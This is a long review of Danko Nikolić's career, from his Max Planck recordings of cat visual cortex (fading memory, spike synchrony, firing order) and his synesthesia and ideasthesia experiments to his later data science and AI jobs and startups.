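# Danko Nikolić's career: from brain research at the Max Planck Institute to AI in industry

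## Education, appointments and employers

Danko Nikolić is a Croatian psychologist and neuroscientist who spent well over a decade at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt. There he recorded the electrical activity of neurons in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. Since about 2016 he has worked in data science and artificial intelligence (AI), and he describes his years in the laboratory as a long detour towards AI.

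Much of the published detail about Nikolić's career comes only from him, through his personal website, interviews and conference biographies, which speakers usually write themselves. Independent records cover only his doctorate, a research fellowship in Frankfurt and one of his industry jobs, though the addresses on his journal papers also show where he worked in particular years.

### Degrees and early research

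Nikolić earned two degrees at the University of Zagreb, in civil engineering in 1992 and in psychology in 1994, followed by a master's degree (1997) and a doctorate (1999) in psychology at the University of Oklahoma. These dates come from the biography that accompanies *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research. Q&A with Danko Nikolić*, an undated interview. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Danko Nikolić* gives the same four years, but this adds little support if both biographies came from the same person. The interview biography lists the master's degree as an M.A., while Nikolić lists it as an M.S. in *Journal Publications*, on his own website. None of these sources explains why he studied civil engineering. He probably studied for both Zagreb degrees at once, since they are only two years apart.

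For his 1994 diploma thesis, Nikolić studied how people estimate short intervals of time and how those estimates relate to alpha activity. Alpha activity is a brain rhythm of roughly ten cycles per second that electrodes on the scalp pick up most clearly when a person rests with closed eyes.

In Oklahoma he turned to mathematical psychology. In his master's thesis, he proposed a random walk model of the trade-off between speed and accuracy, in which people who hurry make more mistakes. Models of this type treat a decision as the movement of a point between two boundaries, one for each possible answer. Small, noisy pieces of evidence push the point one way or the other, and the person answers when it reaches a boundary. Setting the boundaries farther apart makes answers slower but more often right, because chance is less likely to decide them. Nikolić had already left for Germany when he and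 Scott Gronlund, one of his two doctoral advisers, published a "tandem" version of the model in 2002.

He also worked with a group around the psychologist Francis Durso on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what will happen next. In a 1995 pilot study, the group compared ways of measuring it in chess players. In a 1997 conference paper and a 1998 journal article, they examined whether it predicts the performance of en route air traffic controllers, who direct aircraft between airports. Nikolić was a junior contributor, listed as fifth author on all three publications.

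The University of Oklahoma's catalogue includes the full abstract of his doctoral dissertation, *Neurophysiological mechanisms underlying the distinction between automatic and controlled processes* (Nikolic, 1999). He started from an old distinction in cognitive psychology. Automatic processes, such as reading a familiar word, are fast, effortless and mostly unconscious. Controlled processes, such as arithmetic with awkward numbers, are slow and need attention, but they let a person cope with new situations. Nikolić asked how the two differ in the brain and answered with computer simulations of neurons that fire rhythmically and at the same moment.

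In these simulations, the synchronous computations had limited capacity, took longer as the task became more complex, and could handle problems the system had not met before. These are all marks of controlled processing, and they allowed the model to account for several of the visual perception experiments that first distinguished controlled from automatic processing. Nikolić also added a learning mechanism that changed the strength of connections according to synchrony. With practice, the system reached its synchronous patterns faster and more reliably and needed less attention, much as a skill becomes automatic. A simulation can show that synchrony could produce the difference between the two kinds of process, but recordings from real neurons are needed to find out whether brains work this way.

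### Frankfurt

Wolf Singer's Department of Neurophysiology at the Max Planck Institute made such recordings. A neuron in the early visual areas responds only to a small patch of the scene and to simple properties, such as the orientation of an edge. A dog behind a fence therefore excites many neurons for the dog and many others for the fence, and something has to mark which neurons belong together. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. Singer proposed that neurons responding to the same object mark this by firing within a few milliseconds of one another, often in step with gamma oscillations, a rhythm of about 30 to 80 cycles per second. The rival view is that the rate of firing carries the information and that synchrony is a by-product. Charles Gray and Singer had reported in 1989 that neurons in the visual cortex of cats oscillate in ways that depend on the stimulus, but such evidence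 is hard to turn into proof. In *Distributed Fading Memory for Stimulus Properties in the Primary Visual Cortex* (2009), Nikolić, Häusler and colleagues, including Singer, conceded that most attempts to separate the relevant variables from the incidental ones had to rely on correlations.

Nikolić joined the institute in 1999, according to the biography in *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research*. The Humboldt Foundation, which funds researchers from abroad to work in Germany, lists his fellowship as starting on 1 September 2000, with Singer as host. Both dates could be right, because he may have worked in the department on other funding before the fellowship began, but no independent record covers those first months. His publications don't show when he started either, because he lists only one journal article between 1999 and 2006, the one with Gronlund on speed and accuracy. More than thirty followed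 from 2006 to 2012. Such a gap is not unusual for a psychologist who had to learn to record from the brains of animals.

His post is harder to establish, because none of the available sources is a personnel record. The Humboldt Foundation lists him as "Post Doc", which describes his standing as a fellow and doesn't cover later years. The Lifeboat Foundation calls him a researcher in the department. The more senior titles come from people who interviewed him long afterwards. Danaylov (2022), in *Danko Nikolic and John Smart on AI, Practopoiesis, and Autopoiesis*, wrote that Nikolić had headed a research lab at the institute for many years, and Menninger (2024), in *Meet The Early Stage AI Startup That Already Worked With NASA*, introduced him as a former group leader.

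The publications do show that he supervised people. Neurotree, a user-edited database of academic lineages, lists Martha Havenith, Shan Yu, Gerald Hahn and Sergiu Pașca as his trainees. Its entry on Nikolić contains an error (it places his graduate training under Daniel Levine at the Max Planck Institute, but the Oklahoma catalogue lists Levine as an adviser at Oklahoma), but the papers support its list of trainees. Between 2008 and 2011, each of the four was first author of an article that listed Nikolić last, the position biologists normally reserve for the senior scientist. Singer was also an author on all four articles. Nikolić most likely arrived as a postdoctoral fellow and came to run a small team inside Singer's department, with Singer's equipment and under Singer's authority. It is therefore fair to say in conversation that he "headed a lab", but it remains unclear whether the institute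 ever gave him the formal title of group leader.

By 2009 Nikolić was also affiliated with the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies, a centre for theoretical research at the city's university. *Practopoiesis* (Nikolić, 2014), which set out his theory of how intelligence arises from a hierarchy of adaptive mechanisms, lists four affiliations for him: the Max Planck department; the Frankfurt Institute; the Ernst Strüngmann Institute, a neuroscience institute that cooperates with the Max Planck Society; and the psychology department at Zagreb. His address for correspondence was still Max Planck. TEDxESA, which hosted him as a speaker, later described him as a research fellow of the Frankfurt Institute and "associated" with the other three. The *About me* page on his own website puts his Max Planck years in the past tense and lists only the Frankfurt Institute and Zagreb as current ties.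 Neither page is dated, so his departure from Max Planck can only be placed between early 2014 and his first job in industry.

Two smaller appointments are thinly documented. Several pages call him "Prof. Dr." but do not specify which university conferred the title or at what grade. It was probably Zagreb, since the psychology department there was among his addresses until at least 2019. He also taught statistics at the Technical University of Darmstadt, according to his conversation with Menninger, who thought he had come to brain research from statistics. Nikolić corrected him, explaining that the teaching was a side job during his Max Planck years and that he had become a statistician through working with the recordings, because somebody had to make sense of the numbers.

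### Industry

Nikolić's first employer outside research appears to have been CSC, an American information technology company. Rise of AI's conference biography, *Prof. Dr. Danko Nikolic*, describes him as a practitioner of machine learning and data science there. CSC merged into a new company, DXC Technology, in April 2017, so the biography most likely dates from before then. Danaylov wrote in September 2022 that Nikolić had started working professionally in AI five years earlier, which would be 2017. The exact month is not on record. Nikolić told Menninger that the Max Planck name helped him gain access to companies. They took his competence in statistics for granted and asked about experience with customers, which he did not have.

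Nikolić next worked for DXC, Teradata, savedroid and evocenta, apparently in that order. The only source that gives the sequence is a freelance profile on WiredWhite, a marketplace for consultants, which seems to list them in reverse. Other sources confirm nearly all of these employers, but the profile needs careful handling. Its description opens with "Based on your resume, here is a much stronger and more personal version", evidently a chatbot's preamble left in by mistake. It also credits him with more than 100 scientific papers, whereas Nikolić himself lists about fifty journal items and some twenty other pieces up to 2023.

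He was a senior data scientist at Teradata, which sells databases and data analysis to large companies. According to Teradata's page *Prof. Dr. Danko Nikolić*, he helped customers with AI and data science problems and pursued the mind-body question in his free time. This is his only industry job documented on an employer's own page, though the page doesn't give dates for it.

At savedroid, a Frankfurt company, Nikolić was CDO (presumably chief data officer) and Head of AI. In Tharawat Magazine's *Interview with Dr Danko Nikolic, PhD*, he said the company was creating a machine that would automatically build savings portfolios of cryptocurrencies. He called the work early but promising, and how it turned out is not on record. He was at savedroid around May 2019, when *Hold Your Methods!* (Jurjuţ, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2019) declared his employment there as a possible conflict of interest.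 The paper used recordings he had made at the Max Planck Institute more than a decade earlier, before 2008, and others did the analysis.

By September 2022, according to Danaylov, he was Head of Data Science and AI at the German company evocenta. He had recently published a handbook of data science and AI, written with several other practitioners.

WiredWhite lists his daily tasks without saying which employer each was for. They include predictive maintenance (forecasting from sensor data when a machine will fail), automation of IT services, recommendation systems, portfolio optimisation and power disaggregation (estimating each appliance's consumption from a building's total). Portfolio optimisation matches savedroid. IT service automation would suit DXC, which sold IT services, but that is a guess, and the other tasks could have been for any of the four employers. The work was ordinary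 commercial data science, quite different from the theory of mind he worked on in the evenings.

He had meanwhile started his own company, Robots Go Mental, in Frankfurt. Menninger dated the founding to 2016, and Nikolić did not correct the date. The company operated alongside his salaried jobs for years. Tharawat Magazine lists him as its chief executive while he worked for savedroid, and as late as 2022 Danaylov wrote that it would "soon" bring a technology to market. The technology, guided transfer learning, controls how much each part of a neural network may change when it learns a new task. In July 2024 Nikolić told Menninger that the company had completed a project with NASA and received a small grant from the state of Hesse, and that its main difficulty was finding the right uses for the method. He was looking for investors, and complained that German ones wanted to see customers first.

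A second, newer company, Gating AI, did not come up in the 2024 interview, but the biography in *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research* names Nikolić as the founder of both firms. He also says there that he is writing a book about stateful gates, components that would rewire a network for about a second at a time. As far as the available sources show, in 2026 he develops AI methods in two small companies of his own and offers consulting and teaching through WiredWhite. The biography and the WiredWhite page are undated, but both are recent enough to cover large language models or the companies that build them. The size and income of his two firms are not public.

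### Stated motives and the early record

Nikolić has explained his change of field several times, with small variations. He told Tharawat Magazine that he began with AI as a teenager, read many books about it and found it impractical. He concluded that nobody could build useful AI without knowing much more about the brain and behaviour, which led him to the doctorate in psychology. He said he did neuroscience "always with the intent of building better AI", and went back to AI when he felt he had learned enough. He told Menninger that he first studied psychology, to understand the brain at the level of behaviour, and then moved on to brain research.

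On his website, Nikolić says his main motive is the explanatory gap, the lack of an account of how physical activity in the brain produces experience and thought. The philosopher Joseph Levine named the problem in 1983. Even if a scientist knew every neuron that fires when a person sees red, and when it fires, that would not explain why seeing red feels like anything. Nikolić uses the term more broadly than most philosophers, for perception and thinking as well as feeling, and says he approaches the gap from two sides. His work on physiology led him to practopoiesis, and his work on behaviour and experience led him to ideasthesia, his name for sensation-like experiences that the meaning of a stimulus evokes. He lists artificial systems with a biological kind of intelligence second, as a use for the theory.

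The two motives are compatible, but the early record supports Nikolić's interest in the explanatory gap better than his interest in AI. All the interviews date from after he had moved into industry, when describing his life as leading to AI from the start would also have helped him present himself as an AI entrepreneur. In 1998, while still a doctoral student, he published "Filling in the explanatory gap or jumping over it", a commentary in the journal *Consciousness and Cognition* replying to the theorist John G. Taylor.

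There is much less evidence of an early interest in AI. The term does not appear in the titles of his three theses or of the papers on chess players and controllers. The dissertation comes closest, since it simulated a network that learns, but its stated aim was to explain human cognition. Some of the Frankfurt work appeared at conferences on neural networks, but its subject was also the brain. The first title on his list to mention AI dates from 2014, twenty years after the diploma thesis. This does not refute him, because a psychology student has little reason to announce an ambition to build machines, but the teenage interest rests on his word alone. An orderly progression from behaviour to the brain also fits the documents rather badly, since the thesis on alpha rhythms came before any of the work on decisions or air traffic control.

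## Recordings from the visual cortex in Wolf Singer's department

A neuron signals to other neurons with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond and hardly vary in size. It can therefore convey information only through the number and timing of its spikes. Most studies of the visual cortex have measured the firing rate, which is the number of spikes per second. Singer's theory of synchrony depends on whether the exact timing carries information that the rate does not, and Nikolić worked on this question throughout his Frankfurt years.

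### Recording many neurons at once

An electrode that follows one neuron at a time can measure its firing rate but not its timing relative to other neurons. The department therefore used silicon probes from the University of Michigan, each with 16 contacts in a four-by-four grid, 0.2 millimetres apart. The researchers placed up to three probes in the cortex at once, which gave them up to 48 contacts. Each contact picks up spikes from several nearby neurons, and software sorts the spikes by the shape of their waveforms. The software cannot always separate the neurons, so the researchers counted "units", each of which is either a single neuron or a small group. In their 2009 study, Nikolić and colleagues had between 25 and 124 units per animal, about half of them groups.

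The recordings came from area 17, the primary visual cortex, in adult cats. The cats were under light general anaesthesia and paralysed by a drug while pictures appeared on a screen in front of them. Anaesthesia keeps conditions fairly stable for hours and rules out attention as an explanation for the results, but the results may not hold for a cat that is awake and looking around.

Researchers measure the synchrony of two neurons by noting the delay from each spike of the first to each nearby spike of the second, then plotting how often each delay occurs. A peak near zero means that the two fire together more often than expected by chance. But a flash of light makes many neurons fire at the same moment, so part of the peak may come from the picture being shown. To estimate that part, researchers pair the first neuron's spikes from one presentation with the second neuron's spikes from another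 presentation of the same picture. Any correlation that remains comes from the picture, and the rest of the original peak must come from synchrony that arises inside the brain, which is the kind Singer's theory is about.

### The fading memory experiment

For the 2009 paper, Nikolić, Stefan Häusler, Singer and Wolfgang Maass showed five cats white capital letters on a black screen, each for 100 milliseconds. Some trials had a single letter, A or D, and others had three in a row, usually with 100 milliseconds of darkness between them. The three-letter sequences differed in one or two places, such as ABC and DBC. The researchers showed each sequence at least 50 times.

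They then simulated a neuron further along the visual pathway on a computer to test what information it could extract from these spikes. Each spike from unit *i* adds 1 to that unit's signal *x<sub>i</sub>*, and this contribution decays as exp(−*t*/τ). They set τ to 20 milliseconds to imitate the brief effect of a spike on a receiving neuron, so a spike counts for 0.37 after 20 milliseconds and 0.05 after 60. The simulated neuron multiplies each signal by a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A sum above the threshold indicates one letter, and a sum below it the other. The researchers used a support vector machine, a standard learning method, to find the weights from nine tenths of the trials, then tested them on the remaining tenth. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

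In the best experiment, this classifier was right nearly every time. Its accuracy peaked 200 to 250 milliseconds after the letter appeared, when the screen had been dark for at least 100 milliseconds. The neurons fired strongly both when a letter appeared and when it vanished, and the second burst was often more informative. In that cat, the classifier still did better than chance 700 milliseconds after the letter appeared, when the recording stopped.

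Neural activity still carried information about the first letter after the second appeared. Across 16 recordings from four cats, accuracy for the first letter peaked at about 80% while the second was displayed, and accuracy for the second peaked at about 75% during the third. In one cat, the same stretch of activity could be used to identify both the current letter and the previous one about 70% of the time. The third letter removed most of the information about the first. Elapsed time alone does not explain this loss, because a letter shown alone could still be identified after 450 milliseconds, when accuracy for the same letter at the start of a sequence had dropped to chance. The abstract therefore describes a "one-back" memory.

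In one control, Nikolić and colleagues replaced the second letter with a plain white screen. The first letter could still be identified from the neurons' response to the screen, even though the screen had no shape to compare with the letter. Any input that made the neurons fire brought out the trace of the earlier letter. The trace also survived when firing fell back to its resting level, so continuous firing in these neurons can't have maintained it. The researchers suggested that lingering inhibition, short-lived changes at synapses or loops through higher brain areas might have done so, but they could not determine which. They found little sign that the neurons were merely tired from responding to the first letter.

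"Memory" is a technical term here. A circuit has fading memory if its present state depends on recent inputs, whose influence gradually dies away. The cats were unconscious, had learned nothing about letters and had no task, and nobody tested their recall. The trace lasted less than a second. The closest human counterpart is iconic memory, the detailed impression that remains for a fraction of a second after a picture disappears. The 2009 paper proposed a link between the two that still had to be tested in perception. Teeuwen, Wacongne and colleagues later did much of that testing in *A neuronal basis of iconic memory in macaque primary visual cortex* (2021). In monkeys doing a visual task, activity that outlasted the stimulus predicted how accurately the animals answered, and it decayed much as iconic memory does.

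The finding counts against models in which the visual cortex processes each image separately and passes the result up a chain of areas. It fits a theory that Maass and others published in 2002, in which a circuit with many feedback connections mixes present and past inputs, and simple neurons downstream learn to extract relevant information. For this to be useful, the circuit must do more than add the inputs together. The researchers tested this by training a classifier, which computes a weighted sum of neural activity, to respond to A then B or C then D, but not to A then D or C then B. This would be impossible if the traces of the two letters simply added up. The classifier succeeded, so the cortex had already combined the traces in a way that went beyond addition.

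Eriksson, Valentiniene and Papaioannou (2010), in *Relating Information, Encoding and Adaptation*, started from a similar idea, that neurons encode a mixture of the current and the previous image. It remains uncertain whether the brain uses this mixture. A classifier shows that the information is available, but the 2009 authors conceded that they did not know how to find out whether real neurons read it in the same way. The task was also easy, since the classifier only had to choose between two alternatives.

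The department's best-known paper with Nikolić as first author found evidence that spike timing carries information, but not that synchrony does, which is less support for Singer's theory than one might expect from his department. The researchers shifted each spike at random, typically by about 20 milliseconds, and retrained the classifier. Its peak accuracy fell by 10.7% on average, so precise timing did carry information. They then combined spike trains from different presentations of the same letters, which destroys internal synchrony but keeps any timing that the picture imposes. Accuracy fell by only 0.8% and 2.0% on average in the two cats reported, so the useful timing was locked to the flashes. Classifiers that had to use one set of weights over 300 milliseconds lost more accuracy, 4.5% and 6.5%, but they relied on slow shared changes in rate rather than precise synchrony. Nikolić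 and colleagues thought that the rapid flashing, five letters a second, had suppressed the faster internal rhythms, which is plausible.

Nikolić and Häusler contributed equally to the paper, according to Nikolić's publication list. Häusler and Maass worked in Graz on the theory of such circuits, while the recordings came from Frankfurt, so Nikolić most likely contributed the experiment and part of the analysis. Maass had the idea of fading memory before Nikolić did.

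### Synchrony and the order of firing

The best case for internal synchrony came three years earlier, in *Brightness Induction* (Biederlack, Castelo-Branco and colleagues, 2006), which used a visual illusion. An unchanging patch of light and dark stripes looks duller when more stripes surround it. Its contrast seems to recover if the surrounding stripes have a different orientation, or if they have the same orientation but are shifted sideways so that the light stripes no longer line up.

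In recordings from 12 cats, the two versions of the illusion corresponded to different changes in cortical activity. Turning the surrounding stripes raised the firing rates of neurons responding to the patch by about 9%. Shifting the stripes did not change the rates but raised synchrony among those neurons, by 20% in one set of recordings and 26% in another. Five human observers judged similar patterns, and as the shift grew, the contrast they saw rose along nearly the same curve as synchrony in the cats. When the researchers separated the patch from its surround with a grey ring, which abolishes the illusion, synchrony fell sharply.

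Julia Biederlack and colleagues concluded that rate and synchrony are complementary ways of making a response stand out, since spikes that arrive together drive a receiving neuron harder. Their evidence is a correlation between activity in the brains of anaesthetised cats and people's judgements. When they rotated the surrounding stripes, synchrony fell by about 10% even though the patch looks brighter, so they had to assume that rate takes precedence when the two conflict. Biederlack was the first author, and Nikolić, the last and corresponding author, probably directed the study.

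In 2011 Martha Havenith, with Nikolić again as last author, reported that synchronous neurons fire with small, orderly delays between them. The group recorded from up to 12 neurons at a time in cat visual cortex and measured the typical delay for each pair. The pairwise delays were consistent with a single preferred order of firing, spread over up to about 15 milliseconds, and this order changed consistently with the stimulus. During strong gamma rhythms, or the somewhat slower beta rhythms, a neuron's place in the order indicated the stimulus almost as reliably as its firing rate. The changes in order were largely unrelated to the changes in rate, so the order could add information about the stimulus.

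Nikolić's own contribution is easier to identify here because much of it was statistical. Delays of one or two milliseconds are hard to measure when spike times scatter over ten milliseconds. In 2006, he and Gaby Schneider published a method for detecting such delays, and in 2007 he alone published a test of whether pairwise delays form a consistent order. Havenith analyzed the firing sequences themselves.

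In *Timescales of Multineuronal Activity Patterns Reflect Temporal Structure of Visual Stimuli*, Jurjuţ, Nikolić and colleagues (2011) examined a wider range of timescales. They looked for patterns across groups of neurons at every scale from near-simultaneous spikes to average rates. They found informative patterns throughout this range, with those of 5 to 20 milliseconds especially prominent. On this evidence, the choice between rate and timing is partly a false one, since a rate measured over 10 milliseconds also shows when the neurons fired.

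### What repeated viewing changes

The last of the cat papers appeared when Nikolić was already in industry. In *Visual exposure enhances stimulus encoding and persistence in primary cortex*, Lazar, Lewis and colleagues (2021) returned to flashed characters to test whether the lingering response improves with repeated exposure. They showed five anaesthetised cats 34 letters and digits in random order, 50 times each, and recorded 443 units over 11 sessions. They then used a classifier to identify the character from 50 milliseconds of activity. Chance accuracy was 2.9%.

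Its best accuracy ranged from 8% to 49.5% across sessions in the early trials and from 16.5% to 59.6% in the late ones. Accuracy improved in every animal, by an average of 27.7% of the earlier value. The neurons became slightly less selective, with more of them responding to each character. Their responses also varied less from one showing to the next, and the difference between their strongest and weakest responses grew. In two cats the average firing rate did not change. The group also simulated a network of 250 simple neurons and obtained a similar improvement from learning rules that act only at individual connections, without reward or instruction.

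It is unclear how far this extends beyond anaesthetised cats. *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex* reports a study in which mice saw a repeated stimulus over five days. The representation of the stimulus improved when it was paired with a reward, but stayed the same or got weaker when it was not. The species, timescale and recording method differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it unsafe to assume that mere exposure sharpens vision in general. One of the cat paper's two reviewers was Maass, Nikolić's co-author in 2009, so the review was not fully independent.

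According to the paper, Andreea Lazar, Singer and Nikolić designed the research. Nikolić also took part in the experiments and the writing, but Lazar alone analysed the data. Max Planck Neuroscience credited the work to Lazar, "a researcher of the Singer Lab", and her colleagues, which seems right.

### The dispute over gamma rhythms

Firing sequences and synchrony both depend on gamma rhythms, but critics have doubted that these rhythms are steady enough to coordinate them, because gamma activity comes in short bursts and its frequency varies. Samuel Burns, Dajun Xing and Robert Shapley argued in 2011 that gamma activity in the visual cortex of monkeys looks more like filtered noise (random activity in which the circuit amplifies some frequencies) than a clock. Nikolić's own group had reported in 2010 that the frequency depends on the stimulus. If so, neurons responding to different parts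 of the same object might oscillate at different frequencies and lose synchrony.

Nikolić, Pascal Fries and Singer replied in 2013 with a two-page article, "Gamma oscillations: precise temporal coordination without a metronome". Neurons need to keep time with one another, but they can do so without an outside clock, just as the players in a string quartet can speed up and slow down together without a metronome. The firing sequences support this, because their order is relative to the cortex's own activity and not to any external event. The same neuron can fire first in successive cycles even when the cycles differ in length.

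This is a good answer to the complaint about irregularity, at least for neurons that share a rhythm. It is a much weaker answer to the other objection, that synchrony is a by-product, because circuits of excitatory and inhibitory neurons tend to oscillate anyway, and even a very regular oscillation might have no function. Settling the matter would require changing the timing of spikes without changing their rates and then testing whether perception changes, which none of the Frankfurt cat experiments did.

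The disagreement continued after Nikolić left the laboratory. *Spike synchrony as a measure of Gestalt structure*, published in 2024, still lists the by-product view and the binding view as the two most prominent, but argues instead that neurons fire synchronously when a stimulus is familiar, so synchrony indicates how probable the stimulus was beforehand. Singer's group has moved in a similar direction without Nikolić. In *Robust encoding of natural stimuli by neuronal response sequences in monkey visual cortex* (2023), Yiling, Shapcott and colleagues reported that neurons in trained monkeys respond to natural scenes in a characteristic order, even when the absolute timing changes. The order was most specific for natural images, which they interpreted as a sign that the cortex compares what it receives with what it has learned. In *Dynamic fading memory and expectancy effects in the monkey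 primary visual cortex* (2024), Yiling, Klon-Lipok and colleagues extended the Frankfurt work on fading memory to monkeys.

These results make it less likely that the firing sequences are peculiar to anaesthetised cats. They don't yet show that the order depends on rhythms or learning. A strongly driven neuron usually reaches its firing threshold before a weakly driven one, and that alone would produce a reliable order, even in the retina.

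## Synesthesia experiments and the concept of ideasthesia

Nikolić studied experience in a separate line of research, with human volunteers, because anaesthetised cats can't report what they see. The volunteers had synesthesia, a condition in which one thing (the inducer) regularly evokes an additional experience (the concurrent). In the most studied form, letters and digits evoke colours, so a black A might evoke red. The colours are involuntary, differ from person to person and usually stay the same for life. About 1 to 2% of people have synesthesia, according to *The Merit of Synesthesia for Consciousness Research* (van Leeuwen, Singer and Nikolić, 2015).

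Nobody else can see these colours, so researchers check for them indirectly. Some ask for the colour of each letter and then ask again, unannounced, months later. In *Synaesthetic Colour in the Brain* (van Leeuwen, Petersson and Hagoort, 2010), synesthetes averaged 91% consistency after about eleven months, while people without synesthesia averaged 32% after less than seven. Researchers also use a version of the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of the ink as fast as they can. Synesthetes are faster when the ink matches the colour the letter evokes than when it conflicts, and other people show no such difference (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

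### Shape or meaning

In 2001 Vilayanur Ramachandran and Edward Hubbard proposed cross-activation, which became the standard explanation. The brain area that recognises the shapes of letters lies beside V4, an area that processes colour. If synesthetes have extra connections between the two, the shape of a letter will also activate V4, and the person will see a colour regardless of the letter's meaning. In a rival theory from the same year, the colours result from feedback that comes from higher brain areas and that the brain fails to suppress, which left more room for meaning to play a part.

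At a congress in Granada in 2009, Nikolić argued that the inducer is a concept. On this view, the shape A evokes red only once the person has recognised it as an A. He called this ideasthesia, from the Greek for "sensing concepts". For some synesthetes, for example, Thursday has a colour, even though weekdays cannot be seen, as Mroczko-Wąsowicz and Nikolić (2014) point out in *Semantic mechanisms may be responsible for developing synesthesia*. The digit 4, the numeral IV and four dots on a die can also all evoke the same colour, though they look different.

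### Opposed colours

Two years earlier, Nikolić had published a result that suggested a sensory basis for synesthesia. The visual system codes colour in opposed pairs, red against green and blue against yellow, so a neuron that responds to blue stops firing for yellow. In *Color Opponency in Synaesthetic Experiences* (2007), Nikolić, Lichti and Singer tested whether synesthetic colours use the same channels. According to *Seeing Colors*, the Association for Psychological Science's press release on the study, each participant worked with the five letters or digits that evoked the strongest colours. Each character appeared in the evoked colour, its opposite or a colour from the other pair, such as red for a letter that evokes blue.

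Opposed ink slowed the participants most, ink from the other pair slowed them much less, and matching ink made them faster. According to the press release, naming took two and a half times as long with opposed colours as with the other pair. This ratio more likely describes the delay than the whole response time, because a Stroop conflict usually adds only a fraction of a second. The release does not give the number of participants. As a control, the same people saw familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue lemon. Whether the two colours were opposites made no difference in this test, so ordinary knowledge of colours did not seem to explain the result. Nikolić and his co-authors concluded that early stages of vision take part in synesthesia.

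This is compatible with ideasthesia, which is a theory about the inducer. A concept could trigger a colour that early visual areas then produce. But the evidence that early vision is involved is weaker than it seemed in 2007, because people without synesthesia who have learned to pair letters with colours can show the same opposition effect, although they see no colours.

### Ten minutes with a new alphabet

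When synesthetes learn a second script, its letters often take on colours from the first. Witthoft and Winawer (2006) described a woman whose letter colours came from a set of refrigerator magnets and had spread to Cyrillic letters that looked or sounded like Latin ones. Researchers did not know how long this transfer takes. In *Immediate transfer of synesthesia to a novel inducer* (2009), Aleksandra Mroczko, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, Singer and Nikolić tried to produce the transfer in the laboratory.

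They recruited 16 synesthetes for whom letters and digits had colours, and taught them characters from Glagolitic, a medieval Slavic script with few letters that resemble familiar ones. Each new character stood for a known letter or digit. Participants practised writing it, then used it in place of the familiar character in 20 handwritten words or number sequences, as an English speaker might write "cat", "map" and "hand" with a strange sign for every *a*. The exercise took less than ten minutes and taught them what the sign meant without teaching them a colour for it.

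Immediately afterwards, most participants saw the colour of the letter or digit that the new character replaced. In Stroop tests, ink that conflicted with this colour interfered with naming, so the association was automatic. The colours also appeared when another person had written the character, which means they did not depend on the participant's own pen strokes.

Mroczko-Wąsowicz and Nikolić later argued that the new colours must have come through the meaning of the symbol, because they appeared so quickly. Learning to perceive something differently usually takes thousands of trials, and the brain could hardly grow new connections between its letter and colour areas in ten minutes, but people can learn what a symbol means in a single trial.

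The argument counts against a new direct connection between the Glagolitic shape and the colour, but it leaves largely open how the Latin letter evokes its own colour. A participant who sees the new sign and thinks of an A may activate the brain's letter area from within, and an old connection from there to V4 could then produce the colour. This would still be cross-activation, with meaning selecting the letter.

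Jürgens and Nikolić avoided part of this problem in 2012 by using invented characters. Twenty German synesthetes studied them for 10 to 15 minutes, and the characters tended to take on the colours of German letters with similar shapes, which Jürgens and Nikolić attributed to conceptual processes. *The role of conceptual knowledge in understanding synaesthesia* (Chiou and Rich, 2014) suggests how that might work. A child may first learn Q as "O with a stroke" and so give it a shade of O's colour. But David Brang and colleagues had reported in 2011 that similarly shaped letters have similar colours, and took this as evidence for cross-activation. Since both theories can explain the result, it isn't evidence for one over the other.

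### Swimming styles

In 2011 Nikolić, Jürgens, Nicolas Rothen, Beat Meier and Mroczko described two synesthetes, both experienced swimmers, for whom butterfly, breaststroke, backstroke and crawl each had a colour. They experienced the colour when they swam, imagined swimming or looked at a photograph of a swimmer. In a Stroop-type test, the researchers showed them photographs of strokes tinted in matching or conflicting colours, and the results supported the swimmers' reports.

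Chiou and Rich call such forms of synesthesia "completely conceptual", which goes slightly too far. A photograph is also a sensory stimulus, and a swimmer who has watched thousands of butterfly strokes might link a colour to the look of the stroke. But swimming butterfly and seeing a picture of it have no sensation in common, so something more abstract probably connects them.

A Stroop effect shows an association but does not prove that anyone sees a colour. Meier and Rothen had demonstrated this themselves, in an experiment that Ophelia Deroy and Charles Spence recount in *Training, hypnosis, and drugs* (2013). They trained 20 people without synesthesia to pair four letters with four colours, ten minutes a day for a week. On the eighth day, the trainees showed a Stroop effect like that of synesthetes, but no conditioned response. To test for one, researchers pair a colour with a startling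 noise until the colour alone provokes a bodily reaction, then check whether a black letter that evokes the colour does too.

In 2013 Rothen, Nikolić and others tested one swimming-style synesthete, and one person they had trained on the same pairs of styles and colours, for both the Stroop effect and a conditioned response. Both people showed the Stroop effect, but only the synesthete had the conditioned response. The conditioned response is therefore better evidence that the colours are real experiences, though it comes from a single synesthete. The Glagolitic experiment used only the Stroop test, so the claim that its participants saw new colours, rather than just associating them with the letters, rests on their own reports.

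### What produces the colour

Chiou and Rich distinguish selecting a colour from experiencing it. In their model, the anterior temporal lobe, a region that ties together what a person knows about an object, links the letter A to the idea of red just as it links bananas to yellow. To experience the red, a synesthete may also need areas more directly involved in vision. A strong connection to those areas would give a vivid colour, and a weak one only a feeling of colour. Chiou and Rich call the brain evidence for this preliminary, but they propose a test. Disrupting the anterior temporal lobe with magnetic pulses should break the link between letters and their colours.

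They also doubt that synesthetic colour resembles real colour as closely as Nikolić's 2007 paper suggested. A real red patch looks redder on a green background, and staring at it changes how the next colour looks. In the studies they reviewed, synesthetic colours showed neither effect. The 2010 brain scans by van Leeuwen and colleagues support this doubt. Colour areas respond less when a colour appears twice in a row, so a black letter that evokes red should weaken the response to a red square if the same neurons handle both. The scans of 19 synesthetes showed no such weakening in the colour areas. The researchers still thought that feedback from higher areas might activate V4.

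Later results suggest a mixture of the two accounts. In another imaging study by van Leeuwen, a direct influence of the letter area on V4 best fitted the data from synesthetes who see colours on the page, while a route through higher areas best fitted the data from those who see them in the mind's eye. In 2021 Lina Teichmann, Rich and others reported that information about synesthetic colours appears in brain signals later than information about real ones, as expected if recognition comes first. However, some earlier recordings showed effects only about 100 milliseconds after the stimulus. In their 2015 review, van Leeuwen and colleagues replied that meaning must then act early too, which makes the theory hard to refute with timing data.

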